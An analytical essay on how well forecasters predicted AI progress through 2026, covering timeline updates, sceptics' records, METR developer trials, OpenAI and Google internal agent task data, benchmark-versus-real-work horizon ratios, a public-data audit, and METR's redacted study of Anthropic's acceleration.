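The largest change came in November, when *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. It also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. In April 2025, one author considered 2027 the most likely year for the superhuman researcher, whereas all the authors now think it will more likely than not arrive by the end of 2027. The post's title says that the intelligence explosion will happen in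 2027 "after all", as if the original forecast had been right, but that forecast made a much weaker claim about 2027.

Lifland and colleagues were influenced most by METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November. If METR is right, that forecast has a Brier score above 0.92, close to the worst possible score of 1. They acknowledge this and list possible explanations, but couldn't settle on one.

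They extrapolated the new trend in several ways. Extending the recent improvement in "research taste", the ability to pick promising experiments, gives a date between July and September 2027. The share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gives late 2027, and employees' own reports of how much AI speeds them up give mid-2028. The team's full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, gives February 2027. The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods depend on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's own figures, and an error in either would make several dates wrong at once.

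Anthropic's redactions also make METR's estimate hard to verify, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that OpenAI found only a small increase in its own rate of progress on a similar measure. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who shares many of the team's worries, thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less than 50% likely. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he says the shift is in the right direction but warns that some people are treating a possibility as the baseline. He also reports that Lifland's median moved from about 2030 to 2027. That move took three months, and its largest single cause was one partly redacted report, which suggests that either the old forecast or the new one was too sensitive to a few observations.

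The forecast also assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", a condition that headlines tend to drop. Suppose the authors gave a 60% chance of success in 2027 without a slowdown and 10% with one, and thought a slowdown had a 30% chance of happening. The overall probability would be

0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45%

so the milestone would be likely under the stated condition and unlikely overall. The authors also want companies and governments to slow down. If that happens, nobody can score the forecast, and if companies pause for only a few weeks, both sides can argue about whether the pause was "substantial".

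### The sceptics' record

Gary Marcus was clearly wrong about progress in mathematics. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted the kind of progress on unsolved problems that followed in 2026, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Todd graded Marcus's claim. The open problems that AI has reportedly solved since make it look wrong, whether or not the most famous proof holds up.

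In May 2026, Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* predicted that Claude Mythos would score under 20%, and perhaps under 10%, on the Remote Labor Index, which measures the share of online jobs that an AI system can complete. The prediction specifies a model, a test and a threshold, so a published score would be enough to grade it. Marcus also predicted that the number of whole jobs AI can replace would remain small "at least for now", but gave no deadline.

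Marcus's broader claim that scaling alone will run out is hard to test for a different reason. He attributes much of the recent progress to tools such as code interpreters and programs that verify answers, which he doesn't count as scaling. The distinction is real, and he may be right about part of the gain. But no rise in test scores could prove him wrong unless somebody first worked out how much of it came from larger models.

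Sceptics rarely give dates for their predictions, but an anonymous reader of Redwood Research's blog did in 2025. The reader argued that reasoning, agents and reinforcement learning were all levelling off, and expected a plateau by the end of the year "unless another architectural breakthrough achieves scale". METR's estimate of the longest 50% time horizon then rose from about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The forecast failed, though the reader could claim that some new method counted as the breakthrough.

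Other doubters expected AI to keep improving, but more slowly. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting group that worked on the timeline for *AI 2027*, predicted that superhuman coders would take about three times as long to arrive as *AI 2027* forecast. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research before 2028, partly because progress that year hadn't been unusually fast.

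Greenblatt later published a correction that more forecasters could imitate. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he recalled expecting models' time horizons on easily checked programming tasks to be about four times those on METR's suite. He now puts the ratio at around 20 and says that well over 100 is plausible. Because he had given a number, readers can see how large his error was.

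Sceptics have predicted AI's effects more accurately than its abilities. Hanania argues in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* that people who predicted rapid improvement have clearly been right, but that the predicted transformation of jobs, growth and daily life hasn't happened. Observer also reports that the agent-run web browsers from OpenAI and Perplexity struggled to attract users, and that OpenAI's shopping feature did poorly in a trial with Walmart.

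Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, made the best-known mistake of this kind. In 2016 he predicted that within five years computers would read medical scans better than people and radiologists would no longer be needed. According to Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), he now says that cheaper readings led hospitals to order more scans, so the work didn't disappear. He also says he had assumed all radiologists were like one former student, who only read scans and never talked to patients. Hinton was wrong that radiologists would no longer be needed, but he was partly right about the technology, since US regulators have approved around a hundred AI systems for reading scans.

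### Whether company leaders were only slightly wrong

Todd's comparison covers the 18 months to October 2026. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and that AI experts did better but still underestimated it. He found that company leaders were mostly the only group to be too optimistic, and "only a little". As a rule of thumb, he says that what they promised in six months took six to 18 months to arrive.

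He reports his own failures. Of five formal forecasts he made from August 2025, three were within his stated ranges and two were much too low. He had also given only a 7% chance to a breakthrough on a major unsolved mathematics problem by December 2027. But in March 2025 he predicted that four sources of progress would keep working through 2028: larger training runs, reinforcement learning, more computation per answer, and software that lets models act as agents. He judges that all four have so far. This prediction is one of the few public forecasts about scaling itself, though he hasn't defined what would count as one of the four stopping.

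The finding about company leaders needs more caution than the finding about panels. A panel answers every question the organisers ask, whereas executives choose what to predict and how precisely, and a grader then chooses which of their statements to grade. If an executive makes 20 predictions, eight are precise enough to grade, and five of those eight come true on time, the success rate is 63%. A friendly grader who counts the 12 vague predictions as successes gets 85%, and a hostile one who counts them as failures gets 25%.

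People tend to remember the predictions that support their side, which has the same effect. In his March 2025 talk, Amodei recalled that around 2019 he and his colleagues had predicted that models would help with coding and earn billions of dollars within five years. Both happened, but listeners can't tell what else the group expected at the time. Townhall instead cited a failed prediction, by Hinton, to argue against regulating AI.

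Todd's rule is also very tolerant, because it lets an event take up to three times as long as predicted. For Amodei's 90% forecast, this moves the final deadline from September 2025 to September 2026. Anthropic's merged code, at over 80% in May, might have reached 90% by then, but the world's code as a whole almost certainly did not. The rule would give Hinton's five-year prediction about radiologists until 2031, so it wouldn't count as wrong yet. A threefold delay may be minor for a six-month forecast, but it matters a lot to someone choosing a career or building a power station.

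Whether almost everyone else underestimated AI progress also depends on what they were asked to forecast. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* graded a survey in which the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The same respondents were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. An older analysis by the funder Open Philanthropy found that forecasters on Metaculus had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated the growth of compute, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. Todd's conclusion is probably right about test scores and revenue since early 2025, but these results don't support a general rule that AI forecasts are too cautious.

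### Bets and interests

Two people who bet on a prediction have to agree on a test, and the odds they accept indicate how likely they think it is. Someone who risks an amount a to win an amount b expects to profit only if they think the chance of winning is above a / (a + b). A person who believes that AGI has a 25% chance of arriving by 2027 should therefore be willing to risk $100 to win more than $300.

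A reader of Astral Codex Ten offered a bet on AI taking over half of all knowledge work to someone who had stated that 25% belief. Before settling the odds, the reader wanted to define "knowledge work" and to count any new jobs created by 2030. The claim was less clear than it had seemed, and the bet can't be settled until they agree on those details. Bets also work badly for the most extreme predictions, because someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe has little reason to care about being paid afterwards.

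Most public forecasters have something to gain whether or not they bet. Amodei's company sells coding models, and talk of rapid progress helps it attract customers and investors. Marcus built much of his public reputation on the limits of these systems. Todd's critics had accused his 2025 article of repeating company hype, so a finding that company leaders were nearly right also vindicates him. The AI Futures Project put a year in the title of its best-known work, but it moved its dates later when the evidence seemed to require it. These interests don't make any of the predictions false, but they are a reason to prefer grades from people who hadn't taken either side.

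Several of these predictions will come due in the next few years, and a grader will have to settle something in each case.

| Prediction | Due | What remains to be settled |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei at Davos in January 2026, reported by Observer: AI handles most software engineering from start to finish | January 2027 | How much human checking is allowed |
| Lifland and colleagues: a superhuman AI researcher | End of 2027 | Whether a "substantial" slowdown took place |
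| OpenAI's goal: an automated AI researcher | March 2028 | The tasks, the success rate and an outside judge |
| Todd: four sources of progress keep working | End of 2028 | How to tell when one has stopped |
| Amodei to the Council on Foreign Relations, with 70% to 80% confidence: models match Nobel Prize winners in many fields | Between March 2027 and March 2029 | Which fields, and by what test |

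## Field trials and companies' records of real work

Better test scores matter to most people only if models also get more done at work, where tasks are less tidy than in a benchmark. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that a work task is often connected to others, its goal may change halfway through, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. For example, someone asked to make a website faster has to find out what is slow, ask which features can go, and decide when to stop.

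Witkin's *Against the METR graph* also cites differences from real work that METR acknowledges: none of METR's tasks involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few punish mistakes.

METR's *Notes* describe a March 2026 study of AI-written repairs that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. METR found that maintainers, who decide which changes go into an open-source project, would have rejected roughly half of these repairs. Some of the rejected work might have become acceptable after feedback, which a human contributor would normally get. Even so, a pass rate of 80% on such a test may mean that only about 40% of the work is ready to use.

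### Timing developers with and without AI

A randomised trial is the most direct way to measure AI's effect on work. METR ran one in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 real tasks from their own projects. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI, so the two groups of tasks should have been about equally hard. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster.

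By these figures, a task that takes an hour without AI takes about 71 minutes with it, but the developer remembers it taking about 48. People can therefore misjudge whether a tool speeds them up or slows them down, as well as by how much. The slowdown finding is now out of date, since it applied to early-2025 tools. It was also limited to people who knew their code extremely well, and 16 developers are too few to represent programmers in general.

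METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer models. Its *Progress Report* (2026) says the new data, published in February, suggest that recent models speed developers up materially. It also says the method has become unreliable, because some developers refused to take part or withheld certain tasks. They expected AI to speed up that work and didn't want to risk having to do it by hand.

Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them and does nothing for the rest. The saving is 25%. If the developer withholds three of the five tasks that AI would speed up, the study covers only the other seven, and the measured saving falls to 14%. METR concludes that the true speed-up was probably larger than its raw data suggest.

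Developers also now run several AI agents at once. Three tasks that would each take 90 minutes by hand might each take two hours with three agents working side by side. Timing each task separately would show a slowdown of a third, even though the developer finishes all three in two hours instead of four and a half. To measure that gain, researchers would have to randomise whole days or weeks of work, and few developers would agree to give up AI for so long.

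METR has looked for substitutes for field trials. In one note, Amy Deng studied 5,305 transcripts of METR's technical staff using Anthropic's coding agent, to see whether the transcripts could set an upper limit on the productivity gain. Transcripts are plentiful, and nobody has to work without AI to produce them. But they include tasks that people would not have done without AI, and counting the hours "saved" on those exaggerates the benefit.

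### More code than finished software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed AI's effects from writing code to publishing software. They found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. At the top of that range, each release took more than twice as much coding activity as before.

Part of the explanation may be that coding is only one step in making software. If it takes up a share s of the work and AI makes it k times faster, the whole process speeds up by

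1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

With k at 2.8, we would expect a 30% gain if coding were about 36% of the work and nothing else got faster. People still have to decide what to build, review it and deal with users. We can't tell from Demirer, Musolff and Yang's figures whether this other work limited the gain, because developers may also have used AI for experiments they never meant to release. The flat downloads are harder to interpret, because users don't gain time when more software is released.

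The same problem affects the companies' own statistics. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR argued in July that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents have made individual researchers more than twice as productive, which is a large gain but only about a quarter of what the code count suggests. OpenAI similarly warns about its own figures that, as automation advances, the tasks hardest to automate take up more of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck.

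### What OpenAI and Google record

On 6 September and 18 November 2026, OpenAI published data on how often coding agents complete its researchers' tasks. The tasks were jobs that people in its research organisation had chosen to give to an agent, not tasks written as a test. "Researcher" in these reports includes managers and staff who build infrastructure.

In the September data, OpenAI used an AI agent to judge whether each task had succeeded, and excluded tasks whose outcome the agent could not determine. OpenAI grouped the remaining tasks by an estimate of how long a person would have needed, without timing anyone.

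Leaving out uncertain cases could change the result considerably. Suppose the agents succeed at 46% of the tasks with a known outcome, and a fifth of all tasks have an unknown outcome. The true success rate would be 37% if every unknown task had failed and 57% if every one had succeeded. Tasks with a clear outcome are also likely to be the most like benchmark tasks, so these records may leave out some of the messiest work.

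According to OpenAI's November figures, agents succeeded without human help on 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, up from 23% in March. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%. The kind of work made at least as much difference as its length. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring a training run, 35% of those launching one, and 25% of those writing code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also gives success rates for broader categories: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

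With differences this large, the overall success rate can rise without any improvement in the model. If half of the tasks are monitoring and half are serving code, the agents succeed 52% of the time. If monitoring grows to three-quarters, the rate rises to about 66%. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged this possibility. OpenAI's September data offer some support for it, since they showed notable growth in the use of agents for monitoring and technical help. But researchers were also delegating longer and more ambitious tasks, which would lower the success rate. Calculating the net effect would require the success rates for each kind of task in each month.

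OpenAI's staff value the agents. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. In another survey, of 101 research staff, the median respondent would give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the agents for three months. METR's first trial is a good reason not to treat such answers as measurements of productivity, especially since nobody had to give up any staff.

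The staff gave the agents less credit for ideas. According to Infobae, the researchers who work on initial training credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on the day of the November report, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. Colleagues who worked on later training and safety monitoring still credited people with every main idea.

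The records also bear on whether scaling stays affordable. In October, the median researcher's use of agents would have cost $2,400 a day at OpenAI's list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year. OpenAI probably spends much less than that to provide the computation. But the agents' running time had grown 11-fold since May, according to Infobae, so some of the extra output came from far more inference compute.

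Google has been less enthusiastic about its own progress. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety and security report on its newest model, finds no significant acceleration of AI research and development as a whole. It says that some parts are becoming automated but that people remain involved. Naam took his data on Google's internal tasks from the company's shorter model card for Argon, which Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists as updated on 13 October.

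Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon explained* relays Google's launch claims that the model cut the resources needed by some quantum algorithms by 40% and found savings that freed more than 300 tebibytes of memory in Google's data centres. These may be valuable results, but Google chose them because they were successes. Without the number of failed attempts, they can't show how often Argon completes a task.

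### Where the ratios of 33 and 41 come from

Naam's comparison puts the internal records and the benchmark trends on the same scale. In his September version, Naam began with a rule of thumb from Epoch AI, that five extra points on the Epoch Capabilities Index go with roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. For a model with index score C, compared with a model of score C₀ whose horizon H₀ METR has measured, the rule gives

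H = H₀ · 2^((C − C₀)/5)

METR put the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at about three hours, so under the rule a model ten points higher should reach about 12 hours. Naam used the rule to estimate horizons of four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol and 11 hours for GPT-6 Astra. He then checked OpenAI's records and found that its agents completed tasks of about 15 minutes without help 80% of the time. His estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 16 times as long.

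By November, Naam had OpenAI's newer data and Google's. Naam now gives three comparisons, all at 80% success:

| What Naam compares with the internal records | Ratio for OpenAI | Ratio for Google |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon converted from the index score of the matching model | 33 | 41 |
| Horizon in the *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| Horizon converted from the best index score on 1 September | 133 | 177 |

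The last row starts from a horizon of 26.7 hours, so the internal horizons must be about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. If the first row uses the same internal figures, its benchmark-based horizons are between six and seven hours.

The ratios of 33 and 41 are the fairest because they compare each company's model with itself. The ratios of 133 and 177 are about four times as large only because their benchmark figure comes from a stronger model. Under Epoch AI's rule, a factor of four corresponds to just ten index points.

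Even a ratio of 33 sounds more extreme than the records behind it. A test-based horizon of six or seven hours implies that a model should succeed at 80% of tasks of that length, but OpenAI's agents succeeded at 35% of tasks of four to eight hours. These percentages and the ratio describe much the same gap. The ratio is so large because success falls slowly as tasks get longer, so tasks have to be much shorter for success to rise from 35% to 80%.

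### Replies to the comparison

One of three replies Naam lists from critics is that the index may be a poor basis for the calculation. The conversion to hours can be unstable. In September Naam put Astra at 11 hours, but in November he put the frontier at the start of September at 26.7 hours. Still, a 33-fold ratio equals five doublings, or 25 index points, which is nearly two years of progress at 14 points a year. The conversion would have to be very badly wrong to account for all of that. Even without the index, METR's direct estimate of about three hours for Mythos Preview is around 15 times OpenAI's internal figure of 12 minutes, although the two figures are for different companies' models.

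Critics also suggested that Anthropic might be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. If so, its models would raise the benchmark frontier while the internal data came from weaker models. This could explain part of the ratios of 133 and 177, but it explains little of the ratios of 33 and 41, where the benchmark and internal data come from matching models. Anthropic's public data don't show agents working alone either. Naam describes a chart from the company in which AI collaborates on or leads more than 90% of research and development tasks but completes none autonomously. METR's inspection of Anthropic found faster progress, but outsiders can't see most of the evidence.

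The reply about impossible tasks is the strongest. Benchmark designers try to remove tasks nobody could do, but researchers regularly ask for things that turn out not to work or that the agent lacks the access to do. Such tasks limit the success rate however good the model is. Naam notes that OpenAI's agents completed only 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. If all those failures were impossible tasks, an agent would need to complete 93% of the possible ones to reach 80% overall.

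The effect on the horizon can be surprisingly large. The table uses METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.5.

| Share of tasks that are impossible | Success needed on the rest to reach 80% | How much shorter the 80% horizon becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | no change |
| 5% | 84% | 1.6 times |
| 10% | 89% | 3.3 times |
| 14% | 93% | 8 times |
| 20% | 100% | it disappears |

If 14% of the tasks were impossible, that would reduce a ratio of 33 to about four. The 14% is an upper limit, since some of the failures on short tasks were surely the agents' own, but even half that share would noticeably lower the ratio.

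Two other differences have the same effect. METR's testers were skilled but new to each project. If OpenAI's estimates of human time assume someone who already knows the code, a task OpenAI labelled "one hour" might have taken METR's testers two, and correcting for that would halve the ratio. OpenAI's standard of success may also be stricter. Maintainers rejected about half of the passing AI-written repairs they judged, and halving an 80% success rate gives 40%, close to the 35% in OpenAI's records. That comparison is only suggestive, because the maintainers judged repairs from a different benchmark and OpenAI's judge was an AI agent.

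These corrections overlap, and they can't all be at full strength, because together they would more than explain the gap. Naam accepts that the comparison isn't like for like but says the difference is much larger than he would expect from that. He is right that a company that hands over seven-hour jobs because of a seven-hour benchmark horizon will be disappointed by most of the results. It is much less certain how much of that is due to the model's limitations, since harder tasks, stricter judging and impossible requests could account for most of it.

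### Whether real work is improving more slowly

The ratio between models' time horizons on benchmarks and in real work, measured at one moment, doesn't show how fast either horizon is growing. If the ratio stays constant, both horizons have the same doubling time, just as a constant proportional error in METR's task lengths would leave the doubling time unchanged. The ratio is evidence against the benchmark trend only if it grows over time.

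Naam says it is growing. By his account, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolated METR trend or *AI 2027* predicted. We can check this roughly using the two groups of tasks in OpenAI's November report. For each month, we fit METR's type of curve to the two success rates, treating every task in a group as having the group's middle length on a logarithmic scale (2 hours 50 minutes and 5 hours 40 minutes).

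| Estimated internal horizon | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6-fold |
| At 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

Two success rates are very little data for fitting a curve, and the 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data, though they are close to Naam's 12 minutes. The same records can support opposite headlines, because the horizon barely changed in seven months at 80% success but doubled about every five months at 50%. That doubling time is between METR's figures for the periods since 2023 and since 2019.

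The horizons grew at different rates because the agents improved most on long tasks. Doubling a task's length cut the odds of success by half in March, but by only a little over a third in October. Failures that have little to do with length, such as missing access or an unclear request, would produce this pattern if they became a larger share of all failures. A constant share of impossible tasks would not produce it, because it would shorten the 80% horizon by about the same factor in both months. Naam's result may therefore reflect a real lack of progress in reliability, or a change in what researchers ask agents to do.

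Test scores from the same company give another comparison. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* gives a rate of 16.4 points a year for OpenAI's internal index, or 9.6 points over seven months. By Epoch AI's rule, that gain would correspond to a 3.8-fold increase in the horizon. The 2.6-fold growth at 50% success is smaller, but because both figures rely on estimates, the shortfall is only weak evidence that real work is lagging. The growth is better evidence against the idea that progress is confined to benchmarks.

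None of these records isolates the effect of scaling, because between March and October OpenAI changed its models, agent software and inference compute, and its staff got better at using agents. To find out how much of the gain came from a larger model, OpenAI would have to test old and new models on the same sample of real tasks, with the same software and budget.

### Counting discoveries

Outsiders can't inspect OpenAI's task records, but many research results are public. *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, an August 2026 note for METR by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush, uses public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to examine whether language models have increased the rate of discovery. If AI is greatly speeding up research, such records should eventually show it, whatever the companies say about their own productivity.

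A count like this avoids several problems with internal data. It doesn't rely on estimates of how long tasks would have taken or on an AI judge to decide what succeeded. The records also go back to before language models existed, so there is an earlier trend to compare with. Anyone can repeat the count to check the result.

The main difficulty is deciding what to count. A list of solved mathematical problems may include both a famous conjecture that experts had failed to settle for decades and a question nobody had seriously tried to answer. If AI solves hundreds of neglected problems in a month, the count rises sharply, but the rate of important discoveries may hardly change. In cybersecurity, the number of reported software flaws can rise because models find more of them, but also because more people are looking or because companies pay more for reports.

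Small numbers add uncertainty. If a field produces 20 notable discoveries in a typical year, chance alone makes the count vary by four or five in either direction, so a rise to 26 would prove little, but a rise to 40 would be hard to explain by luck. Discoveries also take time to check and publish, so a speed-up that began a few months ago may not show in a public count. An unchanged count is therefore better evidence against a large speed-up than against a modest one.

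Public contests with a fixed goal avoid the problem of comparing discoveries. In the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model to a set loss in the shortest time. An April 2026 note by METR classified the contributions by whether they came from people or AI agents. Every improvement has a date, a measured time saving and public code, so readers can track the agents' share over time. The contest covers only a very small model, and its improvements may not help in a billion-dollar training run.

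## What is missing from the public record

Outsiders need figures for both a model's ability and its training compute to know how much the ability depends on the compute. Costa's August 2026 audit, the preprint that compared MMLU with MMLU-Pro, also counted how often both figures were available for 62 models. Costa set out to forecast AI milestones from public data, but concluded that the data couldn't support a forecast without strong extra assumptions. He worked alone and selected the models himself, so his percentages may not hold for AI models in general.

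### Compute or ability, but seldom both

The sample has 27 closed models and 35 open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. Costa's totals divide them as follows.

| | METR time horizon | No METR time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Compute estimate | 7 models | 36 models |
| No compute estimate | 19 models | 0 models |

All 35 open-weight models have a compute estimate and no METR horizon. The 19 models with a horizon but no compute estimate are all closed, and they include every closed model in the sample from 2026.

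Seven models are too few to show how much extra compute lengthens time horizons. Adding more models of the same kind wouldn't help much, because compute has grown while training methods have improved. Suppose horizons grow 3.6-fold a year, METR's average since 2019, while compute grows fourfold. If compute causes all of the growth in horizons, ten times the compute makes the horizon 8.4 times as long. If better methods cause half of the growth (on a logarithmic scale), ten times the compute makes the horizon only 2.9 times as long. If methods cause all of it, extra compute doesn't lengthen the horizon. When compute rises steadily over time, all three explanations fit the data equally well.

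To tell them apart, researchers need models from about the same date that used very different amounts of compute. Open-weight models often come in several sizes, and anyone can test them without a company's permission. Costa recommends testing a fixed panel of them repeatedly. The results might not apply to the leading closed models, which are generally stronger. Some open models were also trained on closed models' answers, so their own training compute understates the total compute used to make them.

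The 19 missing compute figures make it hard to tell whether the gains of 2026 came from bigger training runs. Costa warns against treating the gaps as random, as the simplest methods for handling missing data do, because companies decide what to disclose. If developers mainly withhold figures for their largest runs, compute growth will look slower than it is. If they mainly withhold figures for models that used less compute than people expected, as GPT-5 did, growth will look faster than it is.

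### One main source and two sets of tasks

METR supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's record (73%), partly because he chose METR's time horizon as a main measure of ability. Only six of the 71 came from peer-reviewed publications.

The 52 results provide less confirmation than their number suggests because they share tasks, human timings and a curve-fitting method. When METR removed a mistaken penalty from its software in March, the horizons of recent models fell together. If another such error remains, averaging the 52 results won't remove it. Costa measures how concentrated his 16 sources are by adding the squares of their shares, which gives 0.542. Dividing one by that number gives 1.85, so the sources offer about as much variety as two equally large ones would.

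A long trend also depends on joining old measurements to new ones. Costa took seven models that METR had tested on both of its task suites and fitted the line

log h_new = a + b·log h_old

where h is a model's horizon on each suite. If b equals one, changing suites multiplies every horizon by the same factor and leaves the growth rate alone. Costa's estimate of b is 1.21, with a 95% interval of 1.02 to 1.39. A tenfold gain on the old suite therefore corresponds to a gain of about 16-fold on the new one, and the interval allows anything from 10.5-fold to 25-fold.

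A slope (b) of 1.21 shortens the measured doubling time even if the models are the same. METR's doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the old suite, and dividing by 1.21 gives 137. The new suite gave 131, so the change of tasks could account for most of the apparent speed-up. The new figure may still be right, because the old suite may have understated growth. Seven models are too few to settle the question, and Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% difference in slope would take about 31. Until it is settled, a chart that combines old-suite measurements of early models with new-suite measurements of later ones may show a bend caused by the change of tasks.

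### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, shows how much more an evaluator can learn from inside a company. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary on a little-known site, the study took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

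According to Mowshowitz, who quotes the study at length, METR could examine benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, estimates of how fast algorithms were improving, staff numbers, and spending on AI agents. Anthropic declined a few requests for information it considered too sensitive.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is a 1.9-fold speed-up on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

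The interval covers only part of the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses of the data gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR suggested that the gap between 1.4 and 1.9 may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Earlier scores that were too low would exaggerate the speed-up. For example, if the index had risen 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points a year since, the ratio would be 1.9, but if the true earlier rate was 13, the ratio would be about 1.5.

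The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three of the study's unreleased models between July and October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the technical document for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model gave an earlier estimate of 1.7, and that METR's estimate was higher because it included unreleased models.

The unreleased models are also evidence on whether the speed-up is a one-off jump or a lasting change. Mowshowitz notes that with public models alone, one could argue that Claude Mythos was a single large jump and that the rate of progress hadn't otherwise changed. In the example above, a one-off jump of 9 points on top of the usual 10 gives the same 19 points in a year as a lasting speed-up. The following year's gain would be 10 points if the jump was a one-off and 19 if the speed-up lasted. Mowshowitz thinks the newest internal models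 rule out the single jump, but readers have to take those models' scores on trust.

METR's finding that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up in progress is important evidence about scaling, but it applies only to the extra progress. Compute growing at its old rate could still account for much of the old rate of progress.

METR's guess that AI's help accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up implies a figure for AI's effect alone. If the total speed-up is r and AI's share of the increase is s, AI alone multiplies the pace by

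1 + s(r − 1)

With a total speed-up (r) of 1.9 and an AI share (s) of 0.8, the result is 1.72, which matches the AI Futures Project's figure. With a total speed-up of 1.3 and an AI share of 0.5, the result falls to 1.15. METR called the AI share highly uncertain and thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

Part of the evidence for AI's share is employees' reports about themselves. In informal polls, staff who used the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered these answers very weak evidence. People had answered quickly, and one person's faster work doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. In METR's own trial of programmers, people had mistaken a slowdown for a speed-up. Interviewees told METR that AI mostly assisted researchers and couldn't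 yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, though some researchers saw early signs that it might soon.

METR saw no strong evidence that algorithms, compute or data would block further progress in the next 12 months. It wasn't confident, because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail. It also warned that the index mostly covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. The true speed-up could also be larger than the estimate if AI is now automating more of the research.

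### What Anthropic withheld

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. Most of the evidence METR found most informative is missing from the public record, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of the bottlenecks, and forecasts for future models. METR says the public must therefore rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

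METR also disclosed facts that help readers decide how far to trust that judgement. According to Bot Mutiny, one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

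Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he said revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would expose commercially sensitive information and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He thought Anthropic had made the right call and said the company was still assessing the trade-off.

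The argument that disclosure would give rivals a roadmap is convincing for training methods and for anything that shows which research is working. It is weaker for overall figures, such as how fast Anthropic's algorithms improved last year, because a rival that learns the figure still doesn't know how to improve its own algorithms. Anthropic was also preparing to go public, so it had its own reasons to control what investors and competitors learned.

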